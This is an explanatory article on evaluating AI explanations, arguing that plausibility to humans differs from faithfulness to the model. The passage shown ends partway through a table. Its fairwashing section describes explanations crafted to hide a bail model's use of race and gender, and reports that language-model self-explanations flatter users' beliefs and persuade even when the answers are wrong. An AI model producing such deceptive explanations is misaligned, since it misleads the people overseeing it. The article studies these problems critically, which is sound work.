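# Making AI explanations understandable, trustworthy and useful: criteria and tests beyond matching human intuition

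## AI explanations and the habit of judging them by resemblance to human reasons

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a model gave a particular answer. It is needed because the most capable models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings acquired in training, and nobody can tell why a model gave an answer just by reading those numbers. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from such a model sees only the answer. XAI methods add a coloured picture, a list of weighted factors or a few sentences of prose. An AI explanation, in this broad sense, is any output meant to tell a person why the model answered as it did.

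Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for explaining AI systems, so they need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Very often they compare it with the explanation a person would have given. A heat map on a brain scan passes if it highlights the tumour, because a radiologist would have pointed there too.

### The main kinds of explanation

Gliomas are brain tumours whose treatment depends partly on their grade. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) trained a neural network to classify gliomas as lower-grade or high-grade from four MRI images per patient, each highlighting different features of the tissue. The network was right in about 88% of cases. If it classifies a patient's tumour as high-grade, an explanation of that answer could take several forms.

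Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the answer. The scores are shown as a heat map for an image, with the most influential regions in the strongest colour, or as highlighted words for a text. One way to get the scores is to cover a patch of the scan, run the network again and note how far its confidence in "high-grade" falls, then repeat for every patch. Another is to compute how sensitive the output is to a slight change in each pixel. LIME fits a small, readable model that imitates the network on variations of this one scan. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. All of these methods work without retraining the network, which helps to explain their popularity.

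A written rationale gives reasons in sentences, for example that the tumour has an irregular outline and that irregular outlines go with high grades. Researchers call a rationale that a language model writes for its own answer a self-explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes systems that answer first and then explain that answer, systems that explain first and derive the answer from the explanation, and systems that learn to produce both together. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, began as a way to raise accuracy, and people now also read it as an explanation.

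A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. A common example is a loan application that the bank's model would have approved if the applicant's income had been 10,000 higher. For the glioma, the explanation might be a second image, almost the same as the patient's, in which the tumour is rounder and which the network classifies as "lower-grade". A counterfactual differs from other kinds of explanation in the question it answers, and it can be a picture, a sentence or a rule.

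Concept-based explanations use ideas that people already have names for, instead of pixels. A heat map marks a region and leaves the doctor to work out what matters about it, while a concept-based explanation would attribute the grade to "irregular shape". For a bird classifier, the concepts might be the beak or the tail.

### What people ask of an explanation

An explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, is easy to confuse with its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it represents what the model did to reach its answer. Some writers call faithfulness truthfulness, fidelity or correctness. The call to keep the two properties apart comes mainly from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They took the terms from earlier work and objected that many researchers confused the two or never named the one they were testing. In their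 example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing and the judge wrongly believes that it reflects the model's reasoning, a legal decision may rest on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

An explanation can seem convincing without accurately describing how a model works, and the reverse is also possible. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems that attach a separate text generator to a model and train it on explanations written by people. The generator learns to write convincing prose, but its training doesn't require that prose to match the model's computation. The reverse happens with a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heat map that highlights the snow looks wrong to anyone who knows dogs, but it accurately shows what the bad classifier relies on.

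Understandability is how well an explanation lets a person follow the steps from input to answer. Utility is how much an explanation measurably improves a user's performance on a task, such as catching the model's errors. A doctor may understand an explanation perfectly without diagnosing any better.

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin, Li and Hamarneh distinguish local trust, a doctor's trust in the system's suggestion for one patient, from global trust, the doctor's trust in the system as a whole. Trustworthiness is instead a property of the system, whether it deserves to be trusted. People can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one.

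### Turning resemblance into a number

Plausibility appeals to engineers partly because they can compute it. Someone marks the regions or words that a person would see as the reasons, and a formula measures how much the explanation overlaps with them.

Take a single MRI slice on which a radiologist outlines the tumour, and let the outline enclose 100 pixels. The heat map gives every pixel a score, so the evaluator picks a cut-off and keeps only the pixels above it; say 120 remain, of which 80 lie inside the tumour. The usual measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area that the two regions share by the area that they cover together:

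IoU = 80 / (100 + 120 − 80) = 80 / 140 ≈ 0.57

A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. Another measure is the share of the heat map that falls inside the outline, which here is 80 / 120, or 0.67, if all the highlighted pixels count equally. The pointing game uses only one point, typically the hottest pixel, and counts a hit if that point lies inside the outline. A method's score is its proportion of hits over many images.

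The choice of measure matters, as two more invented heat maps on the same slice show.

| Heat map | Pixels highlighted | Pixels inside the tumour | IoU | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly on the tumour | 120 | 80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Small spot within the tumour | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Whole tumour and much healthy tissue | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

IoU gives the small spot and the sprawling patch similar scores, although a neurosurgeon would be unlikely to confuse them. The small spot gets a perfect score for the share of its area inside the tumour, even though it covers only a fifth of the tumour. A stricter cut-off shrinks the highlighted region and so changes the IoU, even when the explanation stays the same.

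Specialists may also care about things that a plain outline leaves out. In the glioma study, one neurosurgeon gave a heat map 75 out of 100. It had picked out the tumour well on one type of MRI image, but the neurosurgeon wanted it to prioritise the contrast-enhanced type, which doctors rely on more for this task. Jin and colleagues therefore designed a measure that takes the share of heat inside the tumour for each image type and weights it by how much the tumour region in that type contributes to the network's accuracy. If the contrast-enhanced image has three times the weight of another, and the shares are 0.2 and 0.9, the score is (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9) / 4, or about 0.38, compared with 0.55 for a plain average.

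The same arithmetic works for highlighted text, with words in place of pixels. For written rationales, researchers often count the words and phrases shared with a human-written rationale. Researchers can also ask people directly instead of using a formula. In the glioma study, six neurosurgeons rated how closely the coloured areas matched their own clinical judgment.

Both routes depend on whose reasons serve as the standard. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a layperson may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms when a doctor would spot its flaw. They also object to scoring against a single human explanation when a task is open to interpretation. Two people who read the same post as hate speech may give different but equally valid reasons, and a model that gives one person's reasons scores lower if the other's are the standard.

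### How common the habit is

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the proceedings of twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method. Of these, 181 (58%) tested the method quantitatively. Only 22% ran a study with human participants, and fewer than a quarter of those studies used experts in the relevant field, or about one in twenty of all the papers.

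Nauta and colleagues sorted the tests under twelve properties and called plausibility "coherence". According to Jin, Li and Hamarneh's tally from the review, 68 of the 181 papers (37.6%) tested coherence, making it the most frequently tested property. Seventy-three papers measured only one property, often coherence.

The count of 68 papers probably understates how common this habit is. A third of the 312 papers, roughly 100, offered no evidence beyond a few examples. Nauta and colleagues describe the usual practice as showing examples, possibly hand-picked, that look reasonable, which amounts to judging plausibility by eye. Adding these papers to the 68 brings the total to just over half, though some of the examples may have served other purposes.

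Some practitioners also judge AI explanations by their resemblance to human reasons. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite a study of 25 people who work with machine learning, in which 32% chose between explanation methods based on plausibility.

The review stops in 2020, before chatbots came into wide use, and evaluation has broadened since. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality. It lists plausibility as one of seven aims, which also include fidelity to the model and consistency. But Sun still describes agreement with human highlights as a common stand-in for plausibility, and Herrewijnen and colleagues find that most studies of the plausibility of self-explanations use either human ratings or comparison with a human explanation.

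For example, in *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, Filvantorkaman, Piri and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for three types of brain tumour and supported its heat maps by measuring how far they overlapped with tumour regions that experts had marked. They report IoU values of up to 0.78 and values of up to 0.88 for the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. These are the same best-case result on two scales, because for any one image Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.78 gives a Dice of 0.88. The paper also reports that five radiologists rated the heat maps favourably, including for usefulness. Those ratings measure the radiologists' opinions, not whether they diagnosed any better with the heat maps.

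### Six reasons for wanting plausible explanations

Jin, Li and Hamarneh collect six reasons from the literature for judging AI explanations by their plausibility, then argue that plausibility should not be a criterion at all.

1. Plausible explanations are easier to understand. If a classifier labels a photograph "bee" and the heat map covers recognisable parts of the insect, a viewer can complete the reasoning from what he or she already knows about bees. Heat on an unidentifiable patch gives the viewer nothing to reason from. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further and treats plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding, on the ground that people need it to make sense of what they see.

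2. Plausible explanations make a system more transparent. A doctor who sees the heat settle on the tumour can put into words what the network seems to be using. Specks scattered over the whole scan leave the doctor about as much in the dark as before.

3. Plausible explanations make a system more trustworthy. Filvantorkaman and colleagues make the clinical version of this argument: radiologists gain confidence in a model's decision when they can see that it concentrates on the actual site of the tumour. Without some such confidence, a hospital has little reason to adopt the system.

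4. People judge one another's explanations this way. A senior doctor who asks a trainee to justify a diagnosis compares the answer with what he or she would have said. Human labels already serve as the answer key when researchers test a model's predictions, so human reasons look like the natural answer key for its explanations.

5. A plausible explanation suggests that the model has learned sound features. A network that grades gliomas from the tumour itself should hold up better at a new hospital than one that has picked up a quirk of the old hospital's scanner. Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept part of this, since training a model to use the features that people use may well improve its predictions.

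6. A plausible explanation suggests that the answer is right. In ordinary argument good reasons tend to go with true conclusions, so a user who cannot check the answer independently might take a strange explanation as a warning. The same three researchers had built this into their glioma study in 2022, where they required that doctors be able to spot the network's errors by judging how plausible its heat maps were.

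## Why a convincing explanation can be a bad one

All six reasons assume that a good explanation from a machine looks like a good explanation from a person. Jin, Li and Hamarneh reject this assumption because people want explanations largely to see when a model has made an error, absorbed a bias, learned a shortcut or, occasionally, found a real pattern that people had missed. A plausibility score measures how well an explanation matches human reasons, so an explanation that exposes a shortcut scores lower for doing so. A heat map showing that the classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow would alert a developer to the problem, but it would get close to the lowest possible score.

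The three researchers compare explanations to peer reviewers or an opposition party, whose job is to find fault. On this view, judging explanations by plausibility is like rewarding reviewers for favourable reviews. The comparison fits a hospital auditing a network or a developer debugging one. It fits less well for a nurse who only wants to know why a dose makes sense for her patient, and some defenders of plausibility begin their argument with the needs of users like her.

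### Whose reasons are the answer key

Human labels can be used to check a network's diagnosis because both are about the patient, but an explanation of that diagnosis is about the network. A radiologist's outline shows where a radiologist would look. The network reached its answer by a separate process, so the explanation can only be checked against the network's own computation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also argues that the human knowledge behind plausibility scores is independent of the model, and that a model may depend heavily on features no person would think to list.

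One objection is that doctors labelled the training images, so their knowledge did shape the network. Jin, Li and Hamarneh reply that a model is a simplified abstraction of its training data and the knowledge behind them, and that a perfect copy of that knowledge would make no errors. This shows that human reasons can't be the standard for judging whether an explanation is correct, but they are still some evidence. A network that grades about nine in ten gliomas correctly probably does use the tumour, so before any test, a heat map that highlights the tumour is more likely to be right than one that highlights the edge of the skull. This reasoning fails when the network has learned a shortcut, which is what an explanation should reveal.

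The same researchers deny that plausible explanations make a system more transparent. They argue that plausibility and faithfulness are conditionally independent given the explanation, meaning that once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility carries no further information about its faithfulness. For example, an evaluator scores a heat map's plausibility by comparing it with a radiologist's outline and its faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Redrawing the outline changes only the plausibility score, and replacing the network while keeping the heat map changes only the faithfulness score.

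The result holds only if human reasons and the network have no other connection, and training on doctors' labels is such a connection. It also applies only to one fixed explanation. Across many explanations, faithfulness and plausibility scores may well rise together, because a heat map on the tumour is both faithful and plausible whenever the network uses the tumour.

Even so, a heat map's appearance doesn't show whether it is faithful to the classifier. A strange heat map could mean that the classifier relies on the snow, or that the explanation method produces bad heat maps of a sound classifier. Nauta and colleagues point out that visual inspection cannot distinguish the two. The evaluator has to check the heat map against the model.

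### Understanding without familiar features

There is a better case for the claim that plausible explanations are easier to understand. Jin, Li and Hamarneh describe understanding as a short chain of reasoning, in which the viewer sees which feature of the input the explanation picks out and then how that feature leads to the answer. Given a photograph of a bee, the viewer might see that the highlighted patch shows four wings, recall that bees have four wings and flies have two, and conclude that the insect is a bee.

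A viewer can follow a heat map that highlights recognisable parts of the insect, but not one that highlights an unidentifiable patch. The researchers add an explanation that highlights features with a low plausibility score but describes them in writing, and the viewer can follow it too. Plausible features are therefore sufficient for understanding but not necessary.

If so, an evaluator who selects for plausibility will discard explanations that people could have understood. Even where the score does apply, it may be a poor guide. For example, a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 may not help the viewer at all if the highlighted region is still ambiguous.

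The example contradicts *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, which makes plausibility a prerequisite for understanding. Part of the disagreement is over what "plausibility" means. If it means overlap with the features that people would mark, one understandable explanation with low overlap refutes the claim. If it means that an explanation makes sense to its reader, the written description has arguably made the odd features plausible, so the example does not refute the claim. But this broader meaning does not support the overlap scores that researchers compute.

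The bee example is also only an illustration, since Jin, Li and Hamarneh assigned the levels of understanding themselves and did not test them on viewers. The "sufficient" level may be too generous. When the heat map highlights the wings, the viewer infers "bee" from them, but the network may have reached that answer differently, perhaps by reacting to the texture of the wings and ignoring their number. In that case, the viewer has a sound argument for the answer but has not learned how the model reached it.

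### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

People who ask one another for explanations usually assume that the stated reasons had something to do with the decision, and that good reasons go with good decisions. Both assumptions often fail for human explanations, but they hold often enough to be useful. For an AI explanation method, both have to be tested. Faithfulness tests check the first. Plausibility scores don't check the second, because they are computed without looking at whether the answer was right.

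| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reasons look plausible** | What the user hopes for | A misleading explanation |
| **The reasons look implausible** | A lucky shortcut, or a pattern new to people | A useful warning |

A misleading explanation is a plausible explanation of a wrong answer. Jin, Li and Hamarneh treat it as a logical fault, since a valid deductive argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion. That standard is too strict for medicine. Irregular outlines are associated with high-grade gliomas, but some irregular gliomas are lower-grade, so a careful doctor can give good reasons and still be wrong. A network can also base its prediction on the tumour and still misclassify it, in which case a faithful heat map would highlight the tumour. No explanation method could eliminate misleading explanations without also hiding what some models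 do. An evaluator can reasonably ask how many there are and whether the choice of method adds to them.

The researchers suppose that an AI model is right 90% of the time and that a hospital is choosing between two explanation methods that differ only in plausibility. The more plausible method makes doctors accept the model's suggestions 5 percentage points more often. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a tenth of the extra acceptances are errors, or 0.5% of all cases. In 1,000 cases, doctors accept 50 more suggestions, of which 45 are right and 5 are wrong.

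The calculation shows that more people accept wrong answers, but whether patients do worse depends on what the doctors would have decided by themselves in those 50 cases. If they would have got 35 right, accepting the suggestions gains ten correct diagnoses; if they would have got 48 right, it loses three. Jin, Li and Hamarneh refuse to weigh such gains against the deception because they put honesty and the user's autonomy before performance. They also prove that, when plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a doctor working with the AI cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone. A hospital whose network outperforms its doctors might still accept the deception to gain accuracy, but the purpose of the explanations would then be unclear.

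### A better model or a better-looking explainer

Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept that a network should learn sound features, and that its explanations will look more plausible when it does. They object to making explanations more plausible by changing the explanation method but not the network.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that explanations are equally likely to look plausible whether the answer is right or wrong.

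| Change | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Explanations that look plausible | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| A more plausible explanation method | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| A network that has learned to use the tumour | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The two changes raise plausibility by the same amount. Changing the method leaves every error in place and gives more of them plausible explanations, while improving the network removes errors, which also improves the heat maps. A developer who looks only at the plausibility score cannot tell which has happened. Jin, Li and Hamarneh add that comparing several methods and keeping the most plausible is itself a way of optimising the explainer, even if the developer never adjusts any of them. Developers often choose methods this way.

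Researchers have tried to use human knowledge during training to make the network "right for the right reasons". Jin, Li and Hamarneh regard this as legitimate as long as the explanations change because of what the model has learned. That may be hard to ensure in practice. If training penalises heat maps that stray from the tumour, the network can lower the penalty by using the tumour, or by changing in some way that affects the heat map more than the diagnosis. Accuracy on scans from other hospitals would be better evidence than the heat maps that the network uses sound features.

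### Evidence from neurosurgeons and sixteen explanation methods

The argument holds only if plausible explanations make people accept a model's answers and more plausible methods produce more misleading explanations. Jin, Li and Hamarneh looked for evidence of both in data from their earlier work on brain tumours.

The data on acceptance come from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded gliomas from 25 MRI cases. For each case, they gave a first judgment, saw the AI's suggestion with a heat map, and then made a final decision. They also rated the heat map's plausibility from 0 to 10, based on how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment. Across the 744 decisions analyzed, the mean plausibility rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed.

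If one decision that agreed with the AI and one that disagreed are picked at random, the first has the higher plausibility rating about three times in four, counting ties as half. The researchers also split the ratings at 5 to separate plausible heat maps from implausible ones. After adjusting for how easy each case was, they estimated that doctors would agree with the AI 94% of the time when the heat map was plausible and 77% when it was not.

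As the researchers acknowledge, agreement with the AI is only a proxy for accepting its advice. With two possible grades, a doctor who had already settled on "high-grade" agrees with an AI that suggests "high-grade" without being influenced by it. The researchers argue that counting such doctors among those who accepted the advice probably hides part of the effect. This assumes that doctors who followed their own judgment rated the heat maps equally low whether or not they agreed with the AI, which seems doubtful. A doctor who already shares the AI's view has every reason to find that its heat map matches their clinical judgment, so the gap in ratings might come partly from agreement raising them.

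The clearest evidence would come from cases in which the doctor first disagreed with the AI and then switched to its answer. The study recorded first judgments, but the analysis does not examine the switches separately. The statistical test also treats the 744 decisions as independent, although they come from at most 35 people reading the same 25 cases. The data are consistent with the claim that plausible heat maps increase acceptance of the AI's answers, but they do not establish the size of the effect.

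To study misleading explanations, the researchers used five neural networks that differed only in their random starting settings and averaged 89% accuracy at grading gliomas. They applied 16 feature attribution methods to each network on the same 74 test cases, which gave 370 explanations per method. They measured an explanation's plausibility as the share of its important features that fell inside the tumour outline. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the probability that the network gave to the correct grade by more than 0.75. For example, a heat map would count as misleading if 90% of its important features were inside the tumour but the network gave the correct grade a probability of only 10%, a difference of 0.80.

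Methods with higher average plausibility tended to have a larger share of misleading explanations. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.84 (p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵).

Much of this correlation follows from the definition. The probability of the correct grade comes from the network and is the same for all 16 methods, so only plausibility can make their counts differ. The correlation could still have been near zero if some methods had produced plausible heat maps for right answers and scattered ones for wrong answers, because those methods would have combined high average plausibility with few misleading explanations. The 16 methods did not do this strongly enough to change the ranking. Each method's count comes from a small number of cases, because only about 39 of the 370 predictions were wrong (89% accuracy) and the threshold of 0.75 includes only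 the confident errors among them.

The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness, which might account for some of the pattern. Jin, Li and Hamarneh suggest that it doesn't, because faithfulness and plausibility are independent given the explanation. But that independence applies to a single explanation, and the comparison here is across methods that produce different ones. They offer better evidence from five methods with similar and relatively high faithfulness, including LIME and Shapley value sampling. The same tendency appears there, though they concede that five methods are too few for a statistical test.

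The second analysis involved no doctors, so it could not show whether doctors would be misled. Together with the neurosurgeons' ratings, it is reasonable evidence that choosing a plausible method can lead people to accept errors, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

The researchers also dispute the claim that plausible explanations build trust in the system as a whole. Plausible heat maps may well raise a doctor's trust in individual answers (local trust), but these gains do not simply add up to trust in the system (global trust). The researchers draw on theories of trust between people, in which trust grows partly through predictability, as each person learns when they can rely on the other and when they cannot. Explanations help doctors learn this about a system by lowering their trust when an answer is doubtful. If explanations look equally good for right and wrong answers,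 the doctor eventually sees a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, and may then distrust the explanations altogether. This last step is a prediction from theory, as the researchers have no data on doctors' trust over time.

### Fairwashing

Misleading explanations can also be deliberate. Fairwashing means explaining an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite *How do I fool you?* (2020), an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, as evidence that plausible explanations can hide what a model has wrongly learned.

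Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated simple rule-based explanations that left out both and used features lawyers consider acceptable. A rule that never mentions race can still reproduce most of the model's decisions if it uses features correlated with race in the data. In a study of 47 law students, those who saw these explanations were much more willing to trust the model than those whose explanation showed that it used race and gender.

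In the glioma data, the deception involved a wrong answer for a particular patient. In the bail experiment, the objection was to the grounds for the decisions, whether or not the decisions were correct. The sanitised explanations in that experiment also matched the model's outputs well, so the obvious remedy of checking that an explanation predicts what the model does is not enough to show that it names the features the model uses.

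The experiment is several years old and concerns short lists of rules. Language models can produce convincing rationales without any special procedure. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that training rewards these models for coherent and helpful text, and that they tend to agree with their users, so their self-explanations are more likely to match what the user already believes. They cite 2026 work by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

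### What the defences of plausibility can keep

The most direct reply to this concern is that many users don't want an account of the model. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes Explanatory AI, which answers "Why does this make sense?", whereas XAI answers "How did the algorithm decide?" Suppose an AI system recommends a new dose of a medicine. A Shapley-based explanation might give the patient's age a score of +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. But the nurse needs to know why the change makes clinical sense given this patient's kidney function and the usual care protocol. On this view, explanations should, where appropriate, put plausibility in the user's context ahead of exhaustive algorithmic detail.

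The researchers interviewed six home-care nursing staff in Germany, whom they also observed at work, and six AI experts. This evidence shows that some users want explanations that make clinical sense and have little interest in how the AI works. The project did not measure decisions, so it cannot show that such explanations improve them.

The reply successfully defends plausibility as a requirement of communication, since a nurse can't use an explanation that makes no sense in her work, however faithful it is. It also changes what she judges, because a clinical justification makes claims about the patient, such as that weak kidneys clear the drug slowly. She can check those claims without knowing anything about the network. But a fluent justification for the wrong dose is still misleading, and perhaps unusually persuasive. Meske and colleagues keep plausibility separate from faithfulness,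 truth and validity in the user's field, and they present Explanatory AI as a complement to XAI. So they disagree with Jin, Li and Hamarneh more about what users need than about what plausibility proves.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would keep plausibility as a criterion but measure it better, by comparing an explanation with several human explanations and recording the expertise of whoever judges it. Using several explanations removes the unfairness of a single standard, but it still treats human reasons as the answer key. Ten people's reasons for calling a post hateful are no closer to the model's computation than one person's. If the evaluator scores each explanation by its best match, adding human explanations can raise its score but never lower it, even when it explains a wrong answer.

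Recording raters' expertise may achieve more. A doctor who notices invented medical content will find some explanations of wrong answers implausible, so experts' ratings may follow correctness more closely than laypeople's. Low plausibility would then warn of errors, which is the use Jin, Li and Hamarneh have in mind when they say that plausibility should be a means and not an end. Whether experts' ratings do this needs to be tested for each task. The analysis of the neurosurgeons' data relates plausibility to agreement with the AI, not to whether the AI was right.

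Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also recommend that people evaluate self-explanations as arguments, whose value does not lie in revealing how the model reached its answer. These positions are in some tension, but both can be right for different users. A doctor who can check every claim in a rationale against the patient's notes may benefit from a good argument even if it doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. A defendant contesting a bail decision needs to know the model's actual grounds, as does the developer checking whether a classifier relies on snow.

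*Towards a Unified Framework* describes a related view, that an approximate explanation can give particular users enough understanding for particular tasks. This is a reasonable defence of simplification, since nobody can use a complete account of millions of numerical settings, but it doesn't justify choosing the approximation that looks most familiar. An explanation that leaves out the snow would suit a dog lover but not the developer, because which omissions are harmless depends on the task.

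## Deciding what an explanation is for and planning a fair test

An evaluator has to decide what an explanation is for before testing it, because the task determines which omissions are harmless. People who use explanation methods often state their aim vaguely. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 20 of whom gave "enhancing trust" as a goal. That aim is too vague to test, because a convincing heat map also enhances trust in a bad network.

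Some systems, such as software that sorts post by postcode, need no explanation (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*). People can do without explanations where errors do little harm, or where long use has shown that the system works. They need them when the designers could not write down everything they wanted from the system. A clinical system might be built to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation gives the doctor a chance to notice this omission.

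### From a vague aim to a measurable outcome

An evaluator makes an aim measurable by naming a user, a goal and a result that would count as success. Most of the goals below come from Jin, Li and Hamarneh's list.

| User | Goal | Result that would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon | Verify an answer | Rejects more of the network's wrong grades without rejecting more of the right ones |
| Hospital auditor | Detect bias | Finds a shortcut that the evaluators planted, and reports none in a clean network |
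| Loan applicant | Contest a decision | Spots a real error in the grounds and gets the decision corrected |
| Developer | Debug | Fixes a fault sooner, and accuracy rises on new data |
| Scientist | Discover | Finds a pattern that holds up in a new experiment |

An explanation that suits one goal may not suit another. *EUCA* (2021), a study of what lay users want from explanations, sorted their needs into checking the model's decisions and improving their own situation. Someone who wants to lower a predicted diabetes risk cannot act on a counterfactual in which they are younger or have different genes. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending XAI Algorithm Boundaries through End-User-Inspired Design*, therefore propose letting users hold constant the features they cannot change and set limits on the others, such as the hours of exercise they could manage. They add that counterfactuals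 can confuse people who want to understand the model.

General advice about good explanations can fail for the same reason. *“Good” XAI Design* tested recommended properties of explanations on 87 members of the public in everyday scenarios. Participants valued comprehensibility most. Contrastive explanations, which say why the model gave one answer and not another, may have had a negative effect overall. Contrastive explanations might still help a doctor choosing between two diagnoses.

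### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, so neurosurgeons would grade gliomas with and without the heat maps. This gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. A cheaper version gives the experts only part of the task. They recommend comparing the AI explanation with one a person has written for the same purpose. If a colleague's notes don't help the surgeons either, any explanation may add little to that task.

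Human-grounded evaluation uses lay participants and a simplified task. Participants might predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what change to the input would alter the output. They might also choose the better of two explanations, but Doshi-Velez and Kim describe that as a quantitative test of face validity, so it still measures plausibility.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula, without human participants, to score some property of the explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters. By that rule, a developer who reports an overlap score should also provide some evidence that people perform better with high-scoring explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers often optimise such scores without checking this.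 They recommend validating each automatic score against human performance on one task, then relying on it only for that task.

The levels suit different stages of the work. Researchers can't expect neurosurgeons to compare 16 explanation methods on hundreds of scans, but they can use a formula to narrow the methods to two or three. They can also show surgeons mock-ups of an ideal explanation before building a method to produce it. If the mock-ups don't improve the surgeons' decisions, the method is probably not worth developing.

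### Plausibility as a clue to something else

Jin, Li and Hamarneh propose a formula for the screening stage. It keeps plausibility but gives it a different job:

utility for a goal = correlation between plausibility and a known signal for that goal

If the goal is to verify answers, the signal is how good each answer was, and if it is to detect bias, the signal is a spurious feature that the evaluators know about. Because evaluators need test cases where they already have the signal, they compute the measure before users get the system.

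Five invented scans show how the measure can reverse a ranking by plausibility.

| Scan | Probability the network gave to the correct grade | Plausibility, method A | Plausibility, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Average plausibility** | | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| **Rank correlation with the probability** | | −0.5 | 1.0 |

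An evaluator who wants plausible heat maps would choose method A, even though its most convincing heat map accompanies the worst answer. Method B's heat maps look poor on average, but a doctor who learned to distrust the worst-looking ones would distrust the right cases.

Jin, Fan and colleagues had already run this calculation in 2022, calling it "verifiability", on the five glioma networks and 16 feature attribution methods used to count misleading explanations. Jin, Li and Hamarneh summarise the result as correlations of around 0.3 to 0.4. The average is 0.37, but the methods differ widely. Occlusion, which covers patches of the scan, and feature ablation, which removes features, both reached 0.52. LIME scored 0.28, and GradCAM, a popular method that builds its heat map from the network's late layers, scored 0.13. Even a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation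 in the ranking of answers, and Jin and colleagues judged the best methods inadequate for checking the network's decisions.

Filvantorkaman and colleagues used a variant of GradCAM for their brain tumour heat maps. Their networks and task were different, so the score of 0.13 does not apply here. But a radiologist checking the classifier's answers would need to know whether the heat maps looked worse when the classifier was wrong, and the overlap scores cannot show this.

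The measure has weaknesses. About nine in ten of the glioma predictions were right, so the correlation reflects variation in the network's confidence among its right answers more than the difference between right and wrong ones. With only two grades, the network's confidence also equals the probability of the correct grade whenever the network is right, so the confidence score alone would probably correlate better than any of the 16 heat maps.

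Jin, Li and Hamarneh also assume that users judge an answer mainly by how reasonable its explanation looks. They restrict the measure to goals where this assumption is fair, such as checking answers, detecting bias and discovering new patterns, and exclude understandability, transparency and trustworthiness.

### The explanation as a neutral test

The formula is based on the view that users ask for explanations to test a hypothesis, as when a doctor wants to know whether to accept "high-grade". Jin, Li and Hamarneh compare the explanation to a statistical test. Just as statisticians don't design tests to favour one result, developers shouldn't design explanations to support the belief that a model is fair or that an answer deserves trust.

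Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and its explanations look plausible for 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. When a doctor sees a plausible explanation, the chance that the answer is right is 90% (720 of 800), the same as before the doctor looked. Now suppose the explanations still look plausible for 80% of the right answers but for only 20% of the wrong ones. A plausible explanation then raises the chance that the answer is right to about 97% (720 of 740), and an implausible one lowers it to about 69% (180 of 260).

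An evaluator needs to know how often an explanation method detects a real effect and how often it reports a false one. These rates correspond to a medical test's sensitivity and false alarm rate. A statistician can usually derive a statistical test's false alarm rate from its assumptions, but an evaluator has to measure an explanation method's rate on cases with known answers, and measure it again when the network changes.

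### What to compare the explanation with

The 35 neurosurgeons saw the network's suggestion and its heat map together. If a doctor's second judgment was better than the first, the improvement might have come from the heat map, the suggestion, or looking at the scan twice. Comparing separate groups of doctors can distinguish these causes.

| What participants see | What this group adds to the study |
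|---|---|
| The case alone | How well people do unaided |
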